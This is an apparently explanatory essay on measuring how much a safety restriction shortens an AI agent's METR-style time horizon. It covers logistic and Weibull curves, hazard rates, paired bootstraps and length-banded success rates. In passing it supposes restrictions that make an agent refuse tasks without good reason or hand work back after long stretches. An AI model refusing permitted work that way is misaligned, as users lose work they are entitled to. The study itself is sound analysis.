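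Subject matter can't fully explain the flat curves, because computer and mathematical jobs, the family closest to METR's tasks, also had a shallow slope. Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data and got a slope of 1.08, four times the slope for their own data. Without METR's shortest tasks, the refitted slope was still 0.99. They also considered errors in the workers' time estimates, which would flatten a curve, but the typical error would have to be more than fivefold to account for the gap. Fitting each model separately didn't produce systematically steeper curves either.

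They think the more important reason may be that the tasks differ in kind. METR's mostly have a definite right answer that a program can check, while much office work has many acceptable answers. The set-up may also matter, because their models wrote one reply of at most 700 words with all the information they needed supplied, whereas METR's agents run commands and must deal with the consequences of their earlier mistakes. For a developer worried about agents, METR's steeper slopes are probably more relevant, though an agent doing office work might have a slope in between.

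The same study shows that a small change in success rate can look dramatic when converted to task length. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success on tasks of an hour and a half rose from about 60 to just over 70 percent. Over the same period, the task length they could handle at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, a more than fortyfold increase. Mertens and colleagues warn that an almost flat curve of success against task length would turn virtually no progress into an extremely short doubling time, and they prefer to report changes in success rates. Their warning applies equally to losses, since a developer could make the capability loss from the same restriction look small or severe by choosing which tasks to measure it on.

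The slope depends on the task set as well as the agent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that a horizon curve combines changes in the hazard rate (the chance of failing at the next moment given no failure so far) during a task with differences between tasks, and that results from many different tasks cannot separate the two. If METR added many tasks whose difficulty had little to do with their length, the curve would flatten even though the agent was the same, and every restriction would seem to shorten the horizon more. Something similar already happens in METR's suite for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, where Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with length.

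Horizons also differ between domains. If the slope is the same, a shorter horizon leaves the ratio unchanged but makes the loss in hours smaller. An 18 percent loss takes more than two hours off a 12-hour horizon. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because models perceive screens poorly. The same agent's horizon there might be 7 to 18 minutes, and an 18 percent loss would take off one to three minutes. On its page of current estimates, METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a loss quoted in hours is hard to interpret without knowing the domain.

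Some tasks may not suit the measure at all. According to Fithian, METR found a low correlation between the time humans take and AI success on questions about videos. METR also mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success on a set of freelance programming jobs and the jobs' prices, which should roughly track the hours they take.

For these reasons, a developer should publish the success rates and the slope along with the ratio. Alternatively, the developer could leave out hours. Fithian proposes reporting each AI system's ability directly on the log-odds scale when human time may be a poor guide to difficulty. For two versions of a model, the difference in ability is the change in log-odds, 0.12 in the running example, and calculating it doesn't require the slope. But few people outside the field have an intuitive sense of what a change of 0.12 in log-odds means.

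### How precisely a ratio can be measured

METR describes the usual error on a horizon as a factor of about two in each direction. If two horizons each had a 95 percent interval that wide and their errors were independent, their ratio would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.7. An 18 percent loss would then be indistinguishable from a large gain.

However, the errors aren't independent, because both versions attempt the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues explain that tasks that take people the same time vary widely in difficulty for AI models. If the suite happens to contain unusually easy one-hour tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long. Much of that error cancels when one horizon is divided by the other.

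How much cancels depends on the correlation between the errors. On a logarithmic scale, if both horizons have an error of size s and the errors have correlation r, the error of the ratio is

s × √(2 × (1 − r))

A factor of two corresponds to an s of ln 2, or 0.69. Applied to an observed ratio of 0.82, the formula gives:

| Correlation of the errors | Uncertainty of the ratio | 95% interval for a ratio of 0.82 |
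|---|---|---|
| 0 | factor of 2.7 | 0.31 to 2.18 |
| 0.5 | factor of 2.0 | 0.41 to 1.64 |
| 0.9 | factor of 1.4 | 0.60 to 1.12 |
| 0.98 | factor of 1.15 | 0.71 to 0.94 |

Even a correlation of 0.9 is too low to rule out the possibility that the restriction did no harm. It would have to be above about 0.96, and higher still for the strongest models, because their horizons have wider intervals. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extends by a factor of about 3.5 in each direction, so a correlation of 0.9 would leave the ratio uncertain by a factor of nearly 1.8.

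It's unclear how strongly the horizon errors of two versions of one model would correlate. Across the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the average correlation in which tasks they completed was about 0.73. This figure is for task results rather than horizon errors, but it shows that even models from different companies tend to fail the same tasks. Two versions of one model should correlate more strongly. However, METR describes the error bars for comparing models as only "a bit smaller" than those for single models. A restriction that changes how the agent works, for example by making it stop and ask for help, could also lower the correlation.

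### Comparing the two versions task by task

When both versions attempt the same tasks, the standard method is to subtract one version's score from the other's on each task and calculate the error of those differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for any comparison of two models on the same questions. Pairing reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance of the two scores, so it helps more the more the models tend to do well and badly on the same questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) also finds a smaller paired error when the two models' results are positively correlated.

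Detecting a small loss still takes many tasks. In one of Miller's examples, detecting a three-point difference four times out of five takes about 969 independent questions if the true difference between the models has a variance of 1/9 across questions. METR's suite has 228 tasks. Even if they were all independent, the variance would have to be below about 0.026, less than a quarter of Miller's figure, for a test to detect the same difference equally often. Two versions of one model might be that similar. But if the slope stays the same, a restriction that lowers success by three points on 12-hour tasks lowers it by only about a quarter of a point on one-minute tasks. The drop in the average score would therefore be smaller than three points and harder to detect.

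Tasks in the same family aren't independent either. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. A developer who treated 20 variants of one METR task as 20 independent pieces of evidence would likewise be overconfident.

Running each task more times can help, because pairing doesn't remove the random variation between runs. Miller calculates that with 198 questions, going from one run of each to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. But METR already runs each task about eight times, and most repeats add little information. Fithian found that in 83 percent of cases an AI system either passed every run of a task or failed every run, whereas the fitted curve would predict about 60 percent if runs were independent. New tasks would usually help more than further runs. Making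 a model's output less random would also reduce the variation between runs, but Miller advises against this because it changes the model's behaviour and can make the comparison between questions noisier.

### Resampling the ratio itself

The developer can calculate an interval for the ratio with a paired bootstrap that draws the same task families and tasks for both versions in each round. Within each task, the developer should still draw runs separately for each version, since luck in one version's run doesn't affect the other's. The interval is the middle 95 percent of the resulting ratios.

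When a resample contains mostly easy tasks, both horizons rise and their ratio changes much less. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), a study of AI assistants, used the same principle to find out whether longer tasks had lower success rates. It tested eight models on 120 tasks and kept all eight results from a task together in every resample.

The developer must also decide whether the two curves share a slope. Sharing one prevents a few failures on easy tasks from tilting one version's curve. The curves can then differ only in position, so every task's result contributes to a single number, the change in log-odds. Estimating the slope from many models instead of just these two also makes it less noisy and gives every restriction tested on the suite the same conversion from log-odds to length.

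Fithian's tests support METR's finding that a shared slope predicts results on held-out task families better than separate slopes do. The shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures. The exception was how accurately the fit estimated the 50% horizon when all tasks were weighted equally. None of these tests compared two versions of the same model, but a shared slope seems better justified in that case because the two versions have most of their training in common.

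A shared slope forces the estimated loss to be the same at 50 and 80 percent, so a developer should also fit the two slopes separately and use the same paired bootstrap to compute an interval for their difference. If the interval excludes zero, the shared-slope ratio omits part of the restriction's effect. If the interval is wide and includes zero, the slope may still have changed by an amount too small to detect with 228 tasks.

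## How small errors at each step shorten the tasks an agent can finish

A developer may know how often a restriction causes mistakes at single steps, such as choosing the wrong command, before anyone has run enough long tasks to estimate the agent's horizon. Estimating how much these mistakes shorten the horizon requires an assumption about how errors accumulate over a task. Researchers disagree about which assumption is right, and the choice can change the estimated loss by a factor of three or more.

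### Independent steps and no second chance

Suppose a task consists of n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability q whatever happened before, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then q^n. Setting this equal to a success rate s and solving for n gives the length of task the agent completes at that rate:

n = ln s / ln q

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used this formula to show that small gains in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model finishes. Small losses shorten them in the same way. An agent that fails 1 percent of its steps has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. If a restriction raises the failure rate to 1.1 percent, that length falls to about 63 steps, a loss of 9 percent. The 80 percent length falls from about 22 steps to 20, which is also 9 percent before rounding. The two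 shares are equal because s cancels when one length is divided by the other:

ratio of lengths = ln q before / ln q after

When error rates are small, the ratio of the new task length to the old is almost exactly the old error rate divided by the new one, so the loss depends on the proportional rise in errors. If an agent used to fail 1 percent of its steps, an extra 0.1 percentage points of failure shortens the tasks it can finish by 9 percent. If it used to fail only 0.1 percent, the same increase halves the length, from 693 steps to 346. Safety training that adds a fixed small risk to every step would therefore shorten tasks most for the most reliable agents.

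An ordinary benchmark score could easily miss such a rise. Agents averaged 28 steps on SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix, and 33 on TerminalBench, which tests command-line work, in the 2,518 runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026). By the formula, raising the failure rate per step from 1.0 to 1.1 percent would lower success on a 30-step task from 74 to 72 percent.

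The formula gives task length in steps, but a time horizon is measured in human working time. A 9 percent drop in the number of steps an agent can complete shortens its time horizon by 9 percent only if the number of steps grows in proportion to human time and the steps in long tasks are no harder than those in short ones.

### A constant failure rate per minute of human work

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea directly to human time. His model gives each agent a constant hazard rate λ, so the chance of failing in the next minute of human work, given no failure so far, never changes. The chance of completing a task of length t is

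S(t) = e^(−λt)

The 50% horizon is then ln 2 / λ, a half-life as in radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The risk over an hour is the same whether the work is treated as one 60-minute block or six ten-minute blocks.

Under this model, H80 is always ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, times H50, which makes H50 about 3.1 times H80. METR measured an H50 of 59 minutes and an H80 of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about four. Ord considered that close enough given the noise, and he liked that the model needs only one parameter, while METR's logistic curve needs two.

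However, Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six, all above the prediction, and the ratio in the running example is about ten. The agent in that example has an H50 of 12 hours and an H80 of 71 minutes, but a constant hazard predicts an H80 of 3 hours 52 minutes. Agents seem to fail more short tasks and pass more long ones than a constant hazard predicts.

People depart even further from a constant hazard rate. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would then imply 6 percent success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data might mix people of different ability.

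The choice between these curves affects how much a restriction appears to shorten the horizon. When the failure rate per step rises from 1.0 to 1.1 percent, success on 69-step tasks falls from 50 to 46.6 percent. That drop corresponds to a 9 percent shorter horizon on the constant-hazard curve and a 20 percent shorter one on the running example's logistic curve, which has a slope of 0.6.

### A hazard that falls as the task goes on

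In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change during a task:

S(t) = e^(−(λt)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. At a k of 0.6, it falls by about a quarter each time the agent gets twice as far into the task.

Hamilton's estimate of k was significantly below 1 for every model, and Ord explained in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that this changed his mind. The better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He put the typical value at about 0.6, although *Within-task hazards of AI agents* gives Hamilton's range for the best models as 0.6 to 0.9. For people it was about 0.37. Newer models had nearly the same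 k as older ones, and their longer horizons came almost entirely from a lower λ.

Solving the Weibull formula for the task length at success rate s gives

H_s = (1/λ) × (−ln s)^(1/k)

H50 is then 3.1^(1/k) times H80, or 6.6 times H80 when k is 0.6. Kwa and colleagues reported ratios of four to six, which correspond to a k between about 0.63 and 0.82. The Weibull curve can therefore reproduce the measured ratios, while a constant hazard cannot.

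Ord still had doubts, because METR's logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull. Claude Opus 4.5 had a very long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, so he had also expected its k to be unusually low. Its estimated k was close to those of other models, though he suspected that there was too little data on any one model to tell whether its k differed from the rest.

A restriction could affect a Weibull curve in several ways. If it raises λ by 10 percent, the effect is the same as making every task 10 percent longer, so each horizon shrinks to 1/1.1 of its old length. If it raises the hazard by 10 percent at every moment, it multiplies (λt)^k by 1.1, and each horizon shrinks to 1.1^(−1/k) of its old length. The table gives the losses for an agent with a k of 0.6.

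| Effect of the restriction | Loss in H50 | Loss in H80 |
|---|---|---|
| λ rises by 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Hazard rises by 10% at every moment | 15% | 15% |
| k falls from 0.6 to 0.55, λ unchanged | 5% | 20% |

When the hazard falls over the course of a task, raising it by 10 percent shortens the horizon more than raising λ by 10 percent does. The last part of the task carries little of the risk, so bringing the total risk back to its old level means cutting a lot of that part. For each of these changes, the percentage by which the horizon shortens is the same at every success threshold. Only a change in k alters the horizons by different percentages at different thresholds.

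An agent that makes 10 percent more fatal mistakes at every step has a 10 percent higher hazard. If the hazard falls during a task, with k = 0.6, the developer should expect to lose 15 percent of the horizon rather than the 9 percent that the step formula gives.

### What happens within a single run

Hamilton inferred the falling hazard by comparing tasks of different lengths. Other researchers have followed models step by step through long tasks made of similar steps, and they mostly report that errors become more common as a run goes on.

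Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. Each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models almost always got the first turn right. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half its runs.

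To find out why accuracy falls over many turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start. It fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models were no less prone to this effect, but models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected.

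Self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones, does not by itself raise the hazard rate, because that rate covers only the first fatal error. If one mistake ruins a task, later mistakes don't affect whether it succeeds. The drop in accuracy with an error-free history is better evidence of a rising hazard rate, because those models had no mistakes of their own to copy.

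Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested more precisely which errors increase as a run continues. In each of 20 runs, he gave Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, a ledger of 400 records, one at a time. For each record, the model had to update a counter, add two numbers, and report whether the record's code had appeared before. Errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19 percent per step before step 200 to 1.1 percent after it. The model made no counter errors in 8,000 steps, and errors in processing each new record stayed at about 0.4 to 0.5 percent.

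However, the later duplicate checks were harder because some codes had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier. Misses did not rise for codes that had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, but the model wrongly reported new codes as duplicates more often, once in 3,860 chances in the first half and 39 times in 3,740 in the second. So the hazard can rise because later steps require more memory, even if the model handles equally hard steps as well as before.

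*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) analysed 10,664 runs by nine models on four kinds of artificial task. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, a constant failure rate per step best described how success declined as tasks got longer. But in long runs, average step accuracy fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last third. Agents rarely recovered after a mistake, so earlier errors may have caused part of this fall.

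Mittal's results suggest a rising hazard more directly, on a task where agents had to follow a hidden chain of links by calling a tool at each one. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded on chains of four links, but on only 67 percent of eight-link chains and 27 percent of 16-link chains. With the same hazard at every link, 67 percent at eight links would mean 82 percent at four and 45 percent at 16. The figures are noisy, since two smaller models did better on 16 links than on eight. Mittal's projections to real benchmarks are less credible, because they derive 42 percent success at eight steps from an average step reliability of 0.61, and 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2 percent.

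In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested five models in 6,000 trials on three kinds of reasoning problem, which needed between 5 and 50 steps. They report that a constant failure rate per step fits the results for all three kinds. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a fitted step accuracy of 86.3 percent on problems about alliances and rivalries. At that accuracy, its chance of solving a problem falls to 50 percent at a length of 4.7 steps.

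They call their curve optimistic because one error makes later ones more likely. But their formula already counts a run as failed at its first error, so later errors can't lower the predicted success rate further.

Some of their own results suggest that the hazard, the chance of failing at the next step, falls as a task goes on. On puzzles about rearranging a grid, the curve fitted to Claude's results predicts 48 percent success at 10 steps and 3 percent at 50, but Claude actually succeeded 25 and 10 percent of the time. A fifth of its correct answers on these puzzles followed at least one wrong intermediate step, so errors that cancelled out may explain some of the successes at 50 steps.

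Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, used 396 more realistic tasks that take humans from under five minutes to over two hours. They ran ten open models 23,392 times in total and concluded that reliability declines faster than linearly as tasks become longer and more complex. Scores with partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A constant hazard would turn 90 percent success at five minutes into 8 percent at two hours. The comparison is rough because partial credit makes long tasks look easier than counting only full successes would, but a rising hazard isn't needed to explain these averages.

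*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The first fault that led to the failure came at a median of 18 percent of the way through the run. If the chance of a fatal error were the same at every step (a constant hazard), the median would be about 41 percent on tasks that agents pass half the time. The early faults are therefore compatible with a falling hazard, but also with a constant hazard on very hard tasks, because an agent that nearly always fails tends to fail early. Agents can also keep going long after a fatal mistake, which makes the mistake look earlier as a share of the run.

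Most of these experiments used small or older models. Sinha and colleagues' tests on reasoning models suggest that self-conditioning, at least, is less of a problem for current agents.

### How easy and hard tasks together imitate a falling hazard

The two kinds of evidence can both be right, because the hazard can seem to fall across a set of tasks even if it doesn't fall within any single task. For example, half the tasks of every length might be easy, with a constant hazard of 0.05 per hour of human work, and the other half hard, with a constant hazard of 0.5 per hour.

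| Human time | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95% | 61% | 78% | 0.23 |
| 4 hours | 82% | 14% | 48% | 0.11 |
| 8 hours | 67% | 2% | 34% | 0.06 |

The apparent hazard falls by almost three quarters between one hour and eight hours, because the agent fails nearly all the long, hard tasks and its remaining successes are on easy ones. This invented agent has an H50 of 3 hours 36 minutes and an H80 of 53 minutes. Their ratio of 4.1 is within the range that Kwa and colleagues measured, even though every task has a constant hazard.

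Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves more generally that any logistic horizon curve with a slope of 1 or less, such as the running example's 0.6, could come from a mix of tasks with constant hazards. Under the paper's model, a Weibull fit with a k of 0.6 shows only that k within each task is at least 0.6. Hamilton's results are therefore compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise during a task.

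Running the same task more than once can help show whether tasks of the same length are equally hard for an agent. If they are, and the agent passes half of them, it should pass both of two runs on a quarter of the tasks. If it instead always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest, it should pass both runs on half of them. METR's tasks are closer to the second case, since Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's repeated runs of a task usually have the same result.

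The gap between the 50% horizons for one pass and for two passes in a row also indicates how the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to pass a one-hour task twice as to pass a two-hour task of the same kind once, so the horizon for two passes should be half the ordinary horizon. It should be about a third of the ordinary horizon if the Weibull shape parameter k within tasks is 0.6, and about 70 percent if k is 2.

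*Within-task hazards of AI agents* applied this test to METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard within tasks. For each of the five strongest models in METR's original release, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer release, they pointed to a rising hazard for nine of the ten strongest models when the analysis included all tasks, but for none when it used only tasks with measured human times. The paper also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which requiring four passes in a row shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4 on average. A constant hazard within tasks would shorten it by a factor of four.

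These findings depend on the strong assumptions that repeated runs are independent and that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. Interpreting the results as changes during a run also requires assuming that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. The apparent rise could instead mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human time. METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations because no task in it appears at several lengths.

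How much a restriction shortens the horizon depends on k within tasks, not on the k fitted across them. If a restriction raises the hazard of every task by 10 percent, the horizon ratio is 1.1^(−1/k), with k measured within tasks. In the invented mix of easy and hard tasks, both horizons would fall by 9 percent, although a Weibull curve fitted to the whole mix would have a k below 1 and suggest a larger loss. Based on the paper's estimates for the ten strongest models in the newer release, the loss would be between 3 and 7 percent. A developer who took k = 0.6 from Hamilton's fit and expected a 15 percent loss would then overestimate it by a factor of two to five.

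None of this affects a conversion that starts from measured success on whole tasks, because those results already include whatever happens within each run.

### Mistakes the agent repairs

The step formula treats every mistake as fatal, but a coding agent can often read an error message and try again. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 5 percent of steps and repairs 80 percent of those mistakes. Then 1 percent of steps ruin the task, so the 50 percent length is 69 steps, as before. Now suppose a restriction lowers the share of mistakes repaired to 78 percent but leaves step accuracy unchanged, so a test of individual steps would show no loss. Fatal mistakes rise to 1.1 percent of steps, and the length falls by 9 percent.

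A restriction can also lengthen the tasks an agent can finish. If it raised mistakes to 6 percent of steps but led the agent to check its work and repair 84 percent of those mistakes, the agent could finish tasks about 4 percent longer than before.

The evidence on how well agents recover from mistakes is mixed. Of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, 72 percent contained information contradicting the mistake before the run failed, and in most of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31 percent of the runs, but no response removed the error. Since the sample contains only failures, it leaves out the runs that agents rescued.

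Serval tested whether the model could recover from a mistake. Partway through the ledger task, he added 10 to the counter in one of the model's own earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When every later message began with the correct count, the model returned to the right number within two steps, again in all 20 runs. A developer could insert the same mistakes into runs of the restricted and unrestricted models and count how often each model corrects them.

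## Why the 50 and 80 percent thresholds can give different costs

In the running example, the 50% horizon (H50) is 12 hours and the 80% horizon (H80) is 71 minutes. A restriction that lowers the agent's success rate mainly on tasks near one of those lengths will shorten that horizon more than the other. For example, a restriction that makes the agent worse at repairing its mistakes will probably lower success most on long tasks, which give it more mistakes to repair. If the restriction instead makes the agent occasionally refuse tasks without good reason, it may lower success as much on five-minute tasks as on day-long ones.

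### The rule for any threshold

In logarithms, the horizon at success rate p is

ln H_p = ln H50 − (1/β) × ln(p / (1 − p))

Writing this once for the restricted model and once for the unrestricted one, and subtracting, gives the horizon ratio at any threshold:

ln(ratio at p) = ln(ratio at 50%) − ln(p / (1 − p)) × (1/β new − 1/β old)

Here β old is the slope without the restriction and β new is the slope with it. At 50 percent, ln(p / (1 − p)) is zero, so the slopes drop out. It rises to 1.39 at 80 percent and 2.20 at 90 percent, so a change in slope matters more at higher thresholds.

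If the slope stays the same, the term in brackets is zero and the cost is the same at every threshold. A fit with a shared slope therefore can't show whether the costs at 50 and 80 percent differ.

As the threshold rises, the cost grows if the restriction makes the success curve shallower. If the restriction makes the curve steeper, the cost shrinks and can turn into an apparent gain. Two success curves with different slopes always cross, so a developer who happened to pick the success rate at the crossing would measure no cost.

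The rule also shows that H80 carries little independent information. Once a logistic fit gives the costs at 50 and 80 percent, those two values determine the cost at every other threshold. If a restriction shortened H50 by 10 percent and H80 by 20 percent, the fit would shorten H90 by about 25 percent, however the agent performed on tasks of that length.

METR's trends at 50 and 80 percent have been very similar, and METR expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. The similarity between the two trends implies that slopes haven't changed much, on average, as models improved. Safety training may change the slopes, because it can add kinds of failure, such as needless refusals, that have little to do with the model's capability.

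### Four kinds of loss

The table shows how four kinds of loss affect the running example, which has a slope of 0.6. The calculations are illustrative, not measurements of any real restriction.

| Kind of loss | H50 after | Cost at 50% | H80 after | Cost at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift: log-odds fall by 0.12 on every task | 9 h 49 min | 18% | 58 min | 18% |
| Flat failure rate: 5% of tasks fail regardless of length | 10 h 4 min | 16% | 44 min | 38% |
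| Shallower slope: 0.60 to 0.55, H50 unchanged | 12 h | 0% | 58 min | 19% |
| Loss on long tasks: slope 0.60 to 0.70, H80 unchanged | 8 h 38 min | 28% | 71 min | 0% |

The flat failure rate needs its own formula, because the resulting curve is no longer a logistic. Suppose the agent fails a share f of all tasks for reasons unrelated to their length, and performs as before on the rest. To succeed on a share p overall, it must succeed on p / (1 − f) of the remaining tasks, so those tasks must be shorter. Solving for the length gives

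ratio at p = (1 − f / (1 − p))^(1/β)

A flat failure rate of 5 percent means five failures in 100 tasks. That is a quarter of the 20 failures allowed at the 80 percent threshold but only a tenth of the 50 allowed at the 50 percent threshold, so the capability cost is much larger at 80 percent.

At a flat failure rate of 20 percent, the agent no longer has an 80% horizon, because its chance of success stays below 80 percent however short the task. Its H50 falls by 57 percent, to about 5 hours 7 minutes. If a developer reported only H50, a customer who needs 80 percent reliability would not learn that the agent had become unusable for them on tasks of any length.

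With the shallower slope, the agent does slightly worse than before on tasks under 12 hours and slightly better on longer ones, with success on 30-hour tasks rising from 37 to 38 percent. Training an agent to check its work more thoroughly could conceivably have this effect, if the checks prevented some failures on long tasks but occasionally caused failures on easy ones. H50 would show no capability cost, even though the agent would have become less reliable on most of the tasks people give it.

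A loss on long tasks can lower H50 without changing H80. Training might cause such a loss by making an agent hand the job back after working for a long time without supervision. In this example, success on 12-hour tasks falls from 50 to 44 percent. Success on 15-minute tasks rises by about one percentage point, because the logistic curve can't represent a loss on long tasks that leaves all short ones unchanged.

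### When a worse agent gets a longer horizon

The costs in the table come from the true success curves. A fitted curve can give quite different costs, and the 50% horizon can even move in the wrong direction.

METR's short-task test with Claude Opus 4.6, read in reverse, shows how this could happen. Suppose an unrestricted model had the altered results, with no failures on tasks under 15 minutes, and a restriction then caused the failures that Opus 4.6 actually had on those tasks. The fitted H50 would rise by a third, from 9 hours to 12, even though the agent had improved on nothing. H80 would fall by more than 40 percent, from over two hours to 70 minutes.

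The mechanism can be checked by hand on a suite with only two task lengths, because a two-parameter curve passes exactly through both success rates. If the lengths are one minute and eight hours, the agent in the running example passes 98 percent of the shorter tasks and 56 percent of the longer ones. When a restriction lowers the first rate to 94 percent and leaves the second unchanged, the slope falls from 0.60 to 0.41. The fitted H50 rises from 12 hours to about 14 hours 34 minutes, a capability cost of minus 21 percent, while H80 falls from 71 minutes to 29.

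H50 rises because 12 hours is longer than any task in this suite. The fit has to extrapolate the curve past eight hours to reach 50 percent, and a flatter curve reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. If the suite contained 24-hour tasks instead of eight-hour ones, the 50 percent point would lie between the two task lengths, and the same loss on one-minute tasks would shorten H50 by 23 percent, to about 9 hours 14 minutes.

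The same damage can look like a gain or a loss depending on whether the suite has enough tasks longer than the agent's horizon. The longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update, which Newsroom America describes, should make a false gain less likely for models as strong as Opus 4.6, but the problem could return as models improve.

A flat failure rate also distorts the fit, though less severely. On the suite of one-minute and eight-hour tasks, a true rate of 5 percent would reduce the fitted H50 by 8 percent, when the true loss is 16 percent, and the fitted H80 by 70 percent, when the true loss is 38 percent. This happens because the fit can only represent the extra failures on easy tasks by flattening the whole curve. A full suite, with tasks of many intermediate lengths, would reduce these errors but not remove them.

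A negative cost can reflect a real improvement, since alignment training has sometimes raised a model's scores. A developer can check by comparing the success rates of the restricted and unrestricted models at each task length. If the restricted model succeeds more often at some length, by more than chance would explain, at least part of the gain may be real. If it does no better at any length, its longer horizon is an artefact of the fitting.

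Giving both versions the same slope prevents this reversal, but the failures on one-minute tasks would then appear as the same percentage loss in task length at every threshold, which is also wrong.

### What to report instead

Success rates for separate bands of task length avoid most of these problems. For the four kinds of loss, the running example would give these rates:

| | 15 min | 1 h | 4 h | 12 h | 30 h |
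|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the restriction | 91% | 82% | 66% | 50% | 37% |
| Uniform shift | 90% | 80% | 63% | 47% | 34% |
| Flat failure rate | 87% | 78% | 63% | 48% | 35% |
| Shallower slope | 89% | 80% | 65% | 50% | 38% |
| Loss on long tasks | 92% | 82% | 63% | 44% | 29% |

A uniform shift and a flat failure rate are almost impossible to tell apart on tasks of four hours or more. On 15-minute tasks they differ by three or four percentage points, which is enough to separate a cost of 18 percent from one of 38 percent at the 80 percent threshold. A developer who wants to know that cost therefore needs precise results on short tasks, even if only long tasks seem commercially interesting.

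In a report on its internal research agents, OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Measured in log-odds, the agents improved somewhat more on the longer tasks (about 1.28, compared with 1.05), although the gains in percentage points were nearly equal (22 and 23). A developer could apply the same check to a loss of capability. If the log-odds fall by similar amounts in every band of task length, one horizon ratio is a fair summary of the loss.

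Grouping tasks into length bands can still hide differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running models. If a restriction mainly affected one of these kinds of work, and one band contained more of it than another, the loss would seem to depend on task length even though it depended on the kind of work.

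The larger difficulty is a shortage of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had just 14 tasks of one to four hours. With so few tasks in that range, failing one more lowers the success rate by seven percentage points, about as much as the largest loss in the table above. Fitting a curve adds information from tasks of other lengths, so a developer with this few tasks still has to rely on it to some extent.

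Researchers can get more tasks by inferring their length instead of timing people. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimated how hard tasks from several benchmarks are for AI models, using only the record of which models passed which tasks. They then used METR's timed tasks to convert difficulty into human time. Difficulty accounted for 81 percent of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time.

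This method has two drawbacks for measuring a restriction. If the restricted model's results help to determine the difficulty of the tasks, its new failures will make some tasks look longer, and the curve will show only part of the loss. The developer should therefore estimate the lengths from other models. Liu and colleagues also counted a METR task as passed if a model succeeded in at least half its runs. Under that rule, an agent that began refusing one run in 20 would still pass nearly all its easy tasks, so the developer should use the predicted lengths but keep the result of every run.

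A curve with a ceiling suits restrictions better than the standard logistic. It multiplies the logistic by a number c, the highest success rate the agent can reach on even the easiest task:

p = c / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

In this formula, h is the task length at which success falls to half of c, which is slightly longer than H50 when c is below 1. METR tried a version with c fixed at 0.995 for every model. A developer measuring a restriction should instead estimate c separately for each version of the model, because a restriction that causes failures at the same rate on tasks of every length lowers c. The cost then has two parts, such as a c that is five percentage points lower and an h that is 10 percent shorter.

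METR's suite has a fair amount of data on the ceiling, because 66 of its 228 tasks are very short, single-step computer operations and METR launches six runs of each. With a true failure rate of 5 percent on these tasks, the standard error would be about one percentage point if all runs were independent, and nearly three if every run of a task gave the same result. That is precise enough to detect a large flat failure rate but not one of 1 or 2 percent. Single-step tasks may also not trigger the refusals that an agent would make while running commands on a real system.

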